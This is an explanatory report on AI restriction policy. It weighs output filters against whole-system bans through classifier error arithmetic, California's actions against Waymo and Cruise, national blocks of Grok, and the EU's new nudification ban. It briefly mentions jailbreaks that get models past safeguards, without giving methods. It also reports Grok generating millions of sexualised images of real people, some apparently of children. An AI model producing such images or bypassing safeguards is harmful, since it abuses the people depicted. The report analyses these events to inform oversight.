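# When to ban a whole AI system rather than filter its outputs

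## What can be restricted, from a single reply to a whole model

An AI system is software whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include chatbots, image generators and driverless cars. When a system causes harm, a government or the system's provider (the company that develops it or offers it to the public) can restrict part of it or all of it. An output filter, one of the narrowest responses, blocks particular requests or replies and leaves the rest of the system running. A whole-system ban makes an entire model or service unavailable, even for lawful uses. Three countries imposed such a ban on the chatbot Grok over sexualised images.

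A ban takes an AI system away from everyone, including people who never abused it, such as a student who used a chatbot for homework. This loss is known as collateral blocking. Because of it, a ban needs a justification that a filter does not, and the argument is usually about what else the government or the provider could have done.

### The levels

The model is the trained AI itself. A deployment is a product or service through which people use the model, and one model often has several deployments. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two of the company's products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as one underlying model with different safeguards.

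- A single reply: when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.
- A feature: a provider can shorten a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.
- A group of users: Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.
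- A place of use: since November 2026 the driverless cars of the taxi company Waymo may use California's city streets but not its freeways.
- One deployment: on 30 June 2026 some American organisations had Mythos 5 back after a suspension, while Fable 5 stayed off until the next day.
- The model behind several deployments: on 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended both products for all users.
- A category of systems: California's 2018 rules kept self-driving vehicles over about 10,000 pounds off public roads, whoever built them.
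- The developer: a company that loses its California permits for driverless operation can run no driverless cars there at all.

The order only roughly matches how broad each restriction is. Closing one popular chatbot may affect far more people than banning a whole category of trucks that hardly anyone has built yet.

Providers can also combine levels. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early toolkit for AI developers that ranges from blocking particular users, through limits on a model's features, permitted uses and frequency of use, to full shutdown. In one of its invented scenarios, people discover that a model works well as an autonomous agent, and some use it to destabilise a small country's government. The company lets all customers keep using the model but cuts the number of prompts each may send per hour, except for emergency services and energy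 firms it has approved in advance.

These restrictions depend on the provider controlling access. O'Brien and colleagues regard them as largely unenforceable where anyone can download a model and run it privately. A government can still close the websites that offer such a model, but copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every product built on it inherits them. The paper gives the example of sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce these images, but the images may appear wherever the model is used, so closing one website doesn't stop them from appearing on another.

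### How an output filter works, and how it errs

The usual filter for a chatbot is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads the user's request, the model's reply or both, and estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. The provider picks a cutoff, and the filter blocks whatever scores above it.

No cutoff perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, because the two overlap. A security engineer who wants to repair a program and a criminal who wants to break into it may use the same words to ask a model for the program's weaknesses. Some people also try to fool the filter with jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust against them. A filter therefore misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones. Lowering the cutoff lets fewer harmful requests through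 but blocks more harmless ones.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1 per cent) are harmful. The provider can choose one of three filter settings or switch the chatbot off.

| Setting (invented figures) | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 0.2% | 200 | 1,998 |
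| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
| Strict | 99% | 3% | 10 | 29,970 |
| System off | 100% | 100% | 0 | 999,000 |

Even at the middle setting, about 91 per cent of the requests that the filter blocks are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common. Each tightening of the filter also blocks more harmless requests for every additional harmful one it stops. Moving from the loose to the middle setting stops 150 more harmful requests and blocks about 53 more harmless ones for each. Moving from middle to strict blocks about 500 for each. A whole-system ban, which switches the chatbot off, is in effect a filter with its cutoff at zero. It stops the last ten harmful requests and blocks nearly 97,000 more harmless ones for each.

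The arithmetic gives every harmful request the same weight, though some would do far more harm than others. If one of those last ten would have produced a working weapon, stopping it might justify losing 97,000 homework questions. The arithmetic also leaves out repeated attempts. If a filter misses 5 per cent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who keeps trying has a better than even chance of success within fourteen tries. Real attempts are not independent, though, and a provider can notice an account with thirteen blocked requests and close it, restricting the user to make up for a weakness in the filter. Fable 5 has similar layers of protection, namely training to decline dangerous requests and later analysis of patterns of misuse.

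Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A better classifier could in principle reduce both, but in practice one that catches more harmful requests often flags more harmless ones too. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocked a wide band of requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In June 2026, after outside researchers reported a way round the safeguards, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99 per cent is Anthropic's own figure for a single technique, so it doesn't show what share of all harmful requests the filter stops.

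Such an overall rate would be hard to measure anyway. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites an experiment in which slightly rewording harmful requests, without changing their meaning, switched leading models between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20 per cent. The experiment tested the models' own refusals rather than separate filters, but a filter that does well on one list of test requests may likewise do worse when those requests are rephrased.

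### Waymo's freeways and Cruise's permits

Driverless cars don't produce replies that can be blocked, so regulators restrict them in other ways. California has tried both a narrow restriction and a broad one.

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing them on freeways. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

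Repetition seems to have counted most against Waymo. Its cars had entered freeway construction zones in May, and the DMV had imposed an earlier restriction. Waymo paused freeway rides across the country, updated its software and began to bring the rides back in late July. Its June recall report to federal authorities described more than a dozen such incursions. When it happened again in November, the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions", as quoted in *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The order did not cover city streets, where Waymo went on providing more than half a million rides a week.

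Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, fared much worse three years earlier. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked to a stop, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for deployment, its public service, with no exception for quiet streets or daylight hours. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver inside, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

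This was partly because the DMV had almost no other option in 2023. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that under the 2018 rules the agency could only suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency vehicles and one had collided with a fire truck, the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet, but only because the company agreed. Rules the agency adopted on 28 April 2026 let it order such limits itself. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, and the Assembly's paper adds road type, hours of operation and a requirement to put a human back in the car. The Waymo order came about six months after the rules were adopted.

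The new rules don't explain the whole contrast, however, because a ban on freeway driving would not have addressed what went wrong with Cruise.

### Faults that can be separated and faults that cannot

A fault is separable if someone can predict where it will occur and block use there while the rest of the system keeps working. The fault in Waymo's cars was separable by road type, at least roughly. City streets also have construction zones, so the order makes sense only if freeway construction zones are much more dangerous or the cars handle them better on city streets. Higher speeds on freeways make the greater danger plausible, but the DMV's stated finding covers only freeway operations.

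A software fault can also be separable because it can be repaired. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV took away the company's permit. Federal investigators later traced the crash to rare rounding errors that had shut down the self-driving system. The company had corrected the code straight after the crash, and the investigators saw no need to keep the three affected cars off the road permanently. The Assembly's paper says the company got its permit back in late 2022, with a safety driver required. By the DMV's present standards the fault looks separable, and the DMV seems to have imposed a broad ban because it had no narrower option.

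Cruise's fault was harder to contain by limiting where or when its cars drove, because a person can end up under a car on any street at any hour. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) observed that the accident had happened under one of Cruise's two permits, but that the car's behaviour raised concerns about the cars running under the other. Suspending one fleet is not enough if both may share the same fault. The order still allowed tests with a human ready to take over.

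The DMV's other ground was that Cruise had not disclosed part of the accident, which hindered the agency's ability to judge whether the cars were safe. When officials met Cruise the day after the accident, the video they saw ended at the car's first stop, and Cruise did not mention the dragging that followed. The DMV learned of it from another government body and received the full footage on 13 October. Such an omission may be the most important kind of inseparable fault, because narrow measures depend on good information. Under the 2026 rules, a company gets a restriction lifted by sending the DMV data on how it has fixed the problem, but this process is of little use if the agency cannot trust the data.

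Chatbots show the same division. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a provider can train a classifier to block it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, and the provider may not be able to block them all one at a time. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when it restored the model. Whether a filter can isolate a fault therefore depends partly on the tools available, and better tools may make it easy to do so within a year.

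Most existing law fits the separable cases better. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States or China, and found that prohibitions cover what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They argue that enforcement therefore has to wait until harm occurs.

### The proportionality test

Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places use the proportionality test to decide whether a restriction goes too far. The test has four steps, and a restriction must pass all of them.

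1. The measure has a legitimate aim, such as protecting people from injury.
2. It actually serves that aim.
3. It goes no further than needed, meaning that no less restrictive means would achieve the aim about as well.
4. Its costs, including the lawful uses that people lose, do not outweigh what it gains.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes a provision of the European Union's AI Act that requires authorities to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" against certain high-risk systems that remain noncompliant. These measures range from restricting a system's sale to withdrawing it, which ends further supply, or recalling it, which also covers systems already in use.

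The same test can be applied to the Waymo order, although the order came from road-safety rules rather than a dispute over rights. Protecting construction workers is plainly a legitimate aim, and cars that stay off freeways will not drive into freeway work zones. The DMV had a strong case on the third step, because lighter corrections after May had not stopped the cars from entering work zones. Its case is less clear on the fourth. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. If that holds on freeways, and if some passengers now travel with human drivers instead, the order could make travel somewhat less safe as well as slower. But the figure covers all Waymo's driverless driving through June 2026, not freeways alone. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that the software changes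 too often for past miles to show much about the current cars.

For chatbots, the disagreement is usually about the third step, particularly the words "about as well". In the invented example above, the strict filter let ten harmful requests through and the shutdown let through none. Whether ten is close enough to none depends on what the ten requests were. Judging this step also requires evidence of how well narrower measures work, which is scarce. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three AI incident databases and sorted the reported responses. They had to add a category for corrective and restrictive actions to their initial scheme. They recorded what organisations reportedly did or promised, but left open whether it reduced harm.

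The fourth step has no numerical threshold either. Aviation standards allow a safety-critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. Levy and Perl found no major AI framework that sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so a court considering a ban has to decide case by case how much risk is acceptable.

The burden of proof matters a great deal when the evidence is thin. In a typical rights case, the person affected first shows that a measure interferes with a right, and the government must then justify it. Canada's Supreme Court took this approach in *R v Oakes* (1986). So if nobody can show whether a filter would have been enough, the government should lose.

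Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company. A company that wants to run driverless cars in California must show that they are safe before it begins, and for ordinary cars the 2026 rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage. The DMV has to make a finding before it restricts a permit, but after that the burden returns to the company. Waymo, for example, must stay off the freeways until it provides evidence that its cars can detect and handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Cruise had 60 days to demand a hearing on its suspension, but the request would not have paused the suspension. A chatbot in Europe or America usually needs no permit to launch, so the burden of proof tends to fall on a government that wants to remove one.

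### Suspensions and permanent bans

Restrictions also differ in how they end. Some are interim measures, temporary orders that an authority makes before the facts are settled. Others last until the company meets a condition. A permanent ban has neither an end date nor a condition for lifting it. A mistaken suspension does less damage than a mistaken permanent ban, so it can reasonably rest on weaker evidence. To defend a permanent ban, a government more or less has to argue that no repair would be good enough.

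That reasoning only works if the suspension can end. In its 2023 statement on Cruise, the DMV promised reinstatement once the company had met its requirements, and added, "There is no set time for a suspension." Cruise never got its driverless permits back. General Motors stopped funding Cruise, which announced in February 2025 that its taxi service would not return. Waymo's restriction has no end date either, but Waymo can still earn money on city streets while it argues for lifting the restriction.

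## Grok and sexualised images: three countries blocked it, others investigated

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026, and all three restored access within about three weeks, whereas Cruise's suspension was never lifted. Britain and the European Union investigated Grok without blocking it, and both investigations were still open late in the year.

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the time also owned the social network X. It had two main deployments: a separate app and website, where people used it in private, and an account on X, which anyone could tag in a public post and which replied in public. The difference matters because X's fixes covered only the account, while at least one country's block covered only the app and website.

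### From an editing feature to millions of images

In late December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit images on the site with one click, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Requests rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in the New York Times. Users asked Grok's account to remove the clothes of women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and the account posted the results publicly. It posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

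Nudification, the use of AI to make sexual or undressed images of real people without their consent, existed before Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, held 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. People had to seek out that forum, whereas Grok was free to use on X and worked on pictures already posted there, and the victim's own followers might see the result.

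X restricted Grok's image generation in two steps. On 8 January (the Center for Countering Digital Hate dates it to the 9th) it limited the feature to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still make them. On 14 January it stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users. FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* reports that X also promised location-based limits on images that break local law. The 14 January change was an output filter and, as is typical of such filters, it was only partly effective. Conger and colleagues found that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

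Neither step applied to the app or the website. After 14 January the standalone app reportedly still undressed pictures of real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. A filter on new images also does not remove old ones. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible.

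### How far to trust the estimates

The Times reporters analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. They used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to identify sexual ones, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 1.8 million of Grok's 4.4 million posts, or 41 per cent, most likely contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, got a higher figure. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them (65 per cent) as sexualised, which scales up to about three million. Of these sexualised images, 101 appeared to show a child, which scales up to 23,338.

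With a random sample that large, chance could move the 65 per cent by less than one percentage point, but the definition matters much more. The group counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, including a man in swimming trunks. It counted men, women and children, while the Times counted only women, which probably explains a good part of the gap between the two figures. A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Flash Report*, found minimal clothing in 55 per cent of Grok's pictures of people, and 81 per cent of the people in those pictures appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives about 45 per cent, close to the Times figure. The 1.8 million therefore looks sound as a cautious estimate, and the three million reasonable for a broader category.

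Neither total is a count of victims or unlawful images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not look at the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell who had consented or whether the original was already sexual. Some of the images may not show a real person. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January. The dispute is a reason to check the group's work, but the Times and AI Forensics also arrived at large numbers.

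The estimate for children is much less certain because it rests on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Reviewers confirmed by hand that each person was clearly under 18, which removed false positives, but the count leaves out older teenagers and any images the software failed to flag. In a different set of more than 20,000 images, AI Forensics found 30 of girls and young women who looked 18 or younger and wore minimal clothing, less than a third of the other group's rate. The true number could be anywhere from several thousand to a few tens of thousands. The category also includes children in ordinary swimwear, which may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of such material, which is more than the estimate can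 support.

The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate both published on 22 January, after all three blocks had begun. The governments acted on complaints and on what anyone could see on X, without a good idea of how many sexualised images there were in total.

### Indonesia: block first, explanation afterwards

Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January under a 2020 ministerial regulation. Article 9 of the regulation requires operators to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material, as VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok* explains. According to the state news agency ANTARA (2026), the regulation gives the government broad authority to restrict platforms that fail to moderate such content.

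The minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights, dignity and safety. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that the ministry initially found that Grok had no effective safeguards against making pornography from real photographs of Indonesian residents. The ministry summoned X's officials to discuss the matter when it announced the block (Reuters, *Govt temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images*, 2026), so X gave its explanation while Grok was already blocked.

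Indonesia restored access to Grok on 1 February, after 22 days, on what the ministry called a conditional basis. X had committed in writing to strengthen technical protection, restrict certain features, tighten its policies and set up incident response. A senior official, Alexander Sabar, called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). The ministry said it would keep testing the measures and cut access again if violations continued, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*.

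### Malaysia: two notices, then a block

Malaysia's communications regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), sent formal notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January (Wong, 2026, *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards*). It demanded technical and moderation safeguards against images that might break Malaysian law, including section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers obscene and grossly offensive online content. X replied on 7 and 9 January, relying mainly on users to report bad images after the fact. The MCMC judged this inadequate because the risk came from how the tool was designed and operated, and it ordered a temporary restriction on Grok on 11 January.

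The MCMC was right about the limits of reporting. By the time someone reports a public image, others have seen it and may have copied it, and no moderation team could keep up with hundreds of thousands of new images a day. The fault was in the step that generated the images, so that was the natural place for a filter.

The regulator called its order "preventive and proportionate" and said it would last until effective safeguards were in place. On 13 January it also announced legal action against both companies. Officials met X's representatives on 21 January, and the MCMC lifted the restriction two days later, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The decision relied on X's initial confirmation that the required measures were working and was subject to continued monitoring. The MCMC did not specify the measures, so outsiders could not compare them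 with the demands in the January notices.

### The Philippines: a block after the main fix

The Philippines acted last, on 16 January, two days after X added its filter to the Grok account. Its Department of Information and Communications Technology asked the telecoms regulator to block Grok nationwide within 24 hours, citing risks to women and minors, as Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026) reported. The department invoked the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 and also cited a 2009 law against child pornography.

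The legal basis for the block was weaker in the Philippines than in the other two countries. In *Disini v Secretary of Justice* (2014), the Philippine Supreme Court struck down the Cybercrime Prevention Act's provision for blocking computer data because it let the executive restrict speech without involving a court. The DPEX Network's opinion article *PH's AI ban* (2026) accused the government of overreach and of neglecting the constitution. The government might be able to answer that objection if it had another valid power to block, but the Act alone looks like a weak basis.

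Renato Paraiso, who headed the Philippines' cybercrime centre, dismissed X's new limits. "We cannot make decisions based on announcements," he told AFP, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Philippines plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes*. Five days later the government lifted the block. xAI had approached the cybercrime centre and pledged to disable image manipulation that could produce deepfakes and to exclude pornography altogether, according to the Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). That pledge was also an announcement. The government says several agencies carried out a technical assessment before it restored access, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026), but five days is a short time to test a system that people can prompt in endless ways.

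### Getting round the blocks

In a national block, internet providers usually refuse to connect their customers to a service's addresses. A virtual private network (VPN) gets round most of these blocks by routing a user's traffic through another country. It takes a few minutes to set up and is often free or cheap. The number of people who used one to reach Grok is unknown.

Users in the Philippines could still reach Grok without a VPN. Its website and app stopped working there on 16 January, but Grok was still available on X, according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI*. The block therefore missed the public account where the flood of images had appeared. Internet providers cannot easily block a single account on an encrypted site, so the government would have had to block all of X or get X to disable the account for Filipino users.

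The Philippine block covered Grok's app and website but not its account on X. This gap mattered less than it might have because X had already put a filter on the account, though not on the app or website. For five days the two measures together covered both deployments, whether or not anyone planned it. The same order would have achieved far less in the first week of January, when the account had no such filter.

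Turkey had taken a narrower approach in July 2025, after Grok posted replies on X that insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A court in Ankara ordered a block on about 50 posts and left the rest of Grok available. An order like this barely affects other users, but somebody has to find each post first, and it doesn't stop new ones. That was feasible for 50 posts but could not have worked for an account that was putting out nearly half a million images a day. A narrow order can also still be harsh, since Turkey punishes insults to its president as a crime and the blocked posts were partly political speech.

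The obvious less restrictive way to stop the images was to switch off the editing of real people and leave the chatbot running, but only X and xAI could do that. A government could ask them to do so, threaten a fine, or block the whole service. Whether a block was proportionate therefore depends heavily on what the government asked for first. Malaysia has the best case of the three because it had asked twice and received two poor answers. Indonesia could point to the same public evidence but does not seem to have given X the same chance to respond before the block. The Philippines could argue that the app was still unsafe, but it would have to explain why it could not have held five days of talks while the service stayed available.

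### Why Britain did not block

Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called the images "weapons of abuse" and told Parliament that X could face a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and a court order blocking the site. Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, but it could not block the site without a court order.

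Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom needs a court order to impose business disruption measures, which can make payment firms or advertisers withdraw from a site, or make internet providers block it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), these orders are meant for the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, and a court may grant one only if it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the United Kingdom. In February, Ofcom said in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) that the law sets "a high bar" for blocking and that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely, because of their effect on freedom of expression.

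The number of images was growing by the hour, and the Act allows interim orders for urgent cases, but they are hard to get. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, sets out two conditions. Ofcom must show that the provider is likely to be breaking an enforceable requirement, and that the harm is too serious to wait for the investigation to finish. Griffiths wrote that, in practice, meeting the first condition takes about as much evidence as a full order. That removes most of the reason to seek an interim order.

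The requirement of a continuing breach made it even harder to get a court order. X put its filter on the Grok account two days after the investigation opened. If the filter worked well enough, there was no longer a continuing breach to take to court, however bad the previous fortnight had been. Griffiths suggested several changes, including orders against services that have stopped a breach but could easily resume it, a lower threshold for interim orders, and a new power for Ofcom to order urgent action itself. The new power might have been the most useful in January, because Ofcom could have told X to turn off one feature.

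Britain's blocking power was also poorly suited to the problem. The Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. X is clearly in the first group. But in February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Act generally excludes images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web. If such images are pornographic, the provider must use age checks to keep children from seeing them, and Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI on that ground. The strongest British measure would therefore in practice have blocked all of X and still left people able to make the same images in Grok's own app. The three Asian governments blocked only the chatbot, and losing that for a fortnight is a nuisance to its users. Blocking X would have cut off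 a major channel of public debate, so a court would have needed much stronger reasons to allow it.

Ofcom's investigation was still open in mid-October 2026, with no provisional finding. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had dropped its assessment of X's duties towards children, without making any finding, after X closed a gap in its age checks that was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. Ofcom aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

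Fines, the usual alternative to blocking, have a mixed record in Britain. By October Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act, totalling more than £7 million, of which two providers had paid a total of £135,000. But most of the fined companies are small and based abroad, and Ofcom expects larger firms to be more likely to pay. Fines are probably a real threat to X, but they work slowly.

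### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X over Grok on 26 January, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and allows a temporary suspension in extreme cases. As of 3 December, the Commission had not announced an outcome.

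Vergnolle, who has studied X's compliance with the Act, found that none of the company's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. On this view, the failure began when the company added an image tool to a huge social network without formally assessing how people would use it, well before December 2025. Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

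If the Commission accepts this argument, it could hold X responsible for how it built Grok into the site without going through images one by one. That finding would be more useful than a count of bad images because it would also apply to the next feature. But it will probably take time, since the Commission needed two years to reach its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in late 2025 for matters such as misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). Vergnolle thinks the EU should enforce its existing rules before adding new ones such as its ban on nudification tools, which took effect in the same week as the article.

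### Did the blocks bring the safeguards?

A commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, praised the three governments for acting early on AI oversight while Western countries were still deliberating. The three governments did get commitments from X within weeks, but it is harder to tell whether the blocks caused X to change Grok, because so much else happened in the same fortnight.

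| January 2026 | Governments | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 3–7 | Malaysia sends its first notice; Ofcom contacts X | X offers Malaysia mainly user reporting |
| 8–9 | Malaysia sends its second notice | X limits image generation to paying users; its second reply to Malaysia is much like the first |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12–13 | Ofcom opens its investigation; Malaysia announces legal action | |
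| 14 | | X stops the Grok account from undressing real people |
| 16 | The Philippines blocks Grok | |
| 21–23 | The Philippines and Malaysia restore access | X and xAI promise or confirm further safeguards |

Malaysia provides the best evidence that blocking worked. Two formal notices had produced only two offers to deal with complaints, but three days after the block X had a filter on the account. The Philippine case adds a little support, since xAI approached the government itself and promised to remove image manipulation, which was more than it had promised users elsewhere.

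But X introduced its first restriction before any country blocked Grok, and the Philippine block came too late to explain the second, the filter of 14 January. That filter applied worldwide, and by then X also faced the British investigation, a British plan to criminalise nudification apps, a new investigation in California, and scrutiny in India, France and the EU. A possible fine of a tenth of worldwide revenue may well have worried the company more than a temporary loss of users in two countries. The first two blocks most likely added to the pressure and perhaps brought the filter forward by some days. X would probably have done something similar without them, if only because the images were so public and so plainly indefensible.

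The promises that X and xAI made to each country are easier to attribute to the blocks, but their value is uncertain. On 22 January, the day after the Philippines lifted its block, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private. xAI may still have kept its promise to the Philippines by applying stricter limits there than elsewhere. In June, researchers found that users could still generate fake nudes with Grok (Hutchinson, *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, 2026). The same month, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) described explicit material still on the platform. A government that restores access on a promise needs a way to tell whether the promise is being kept. Indonesia, at least, said that it would keep testing Grok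 and block it again if necessary.

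## European Union law: bans that depend on missing safeguards, and powers to withdraw

Since 2 December 2026, European Union law has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. An app sold for undressing people in photographs breaks this law by its purpose alone. A general chatbot or image generator breaks it only if it can readily make such images and its safeguards are too weak, so improving its filter can make it lawful.

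Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the AI practices that the EU forbids altogether. The regulation otherwise mostly simplifies and postpones parts of the Act. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Euronews (2026), about four months after the flood of Grok images. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

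### Which images the ban covers

The official text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. For child sexual abuse material, it makes an exception for work that national law permits, such as criminal investigations.

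The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) opens with recitals, numbered explanations that guide courts but do not bind them. The recitals define intimate parts to include genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. They exclude from the ban cartoons and realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts stay covered. Changing the background of an existing nude picture also falls outside the ban, because the edit reveals nothing more.

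Many of the Grok images would therefore have escaped the ban, since a picture of an adult in a bikini usually shows no intimate parts as the law defines them. According to the recitals, the definition is narrow in order to limit interference with freedom of expression. That is a reasonable aim, but a provider could obey the ban and still let users humiliate people on a large scale.

### Two routes for providers and one rule for deployers

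A provider breaks the ban if it puts a system on the EU market in either of two situations.

- By purpose: the provider intends the system to make the prohibited material. The AI Act judges purpose by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, so calling an app a photo editor does not help if its advertisements show people losing their clothes.
- By missing safeguards: the system's design, training or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards have to prevent the material reliably and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

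The safeguards route applies only if the result is foreseeable and protection against it is poor, so a program that only writes weather reports needs no nudity filter. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) presents missing safeguards as a separate ground, but the official text joins the two conditions with "and". The word "reproducible" probably also excludes an accidental image that nobody can produce again.

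The recitals give examples of safeguards at every stage, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the system producing the material. An authority still has to find a breach, but because the effect of the safeguards must be demonstrable, a provider with no test results will struggle to defend itself.

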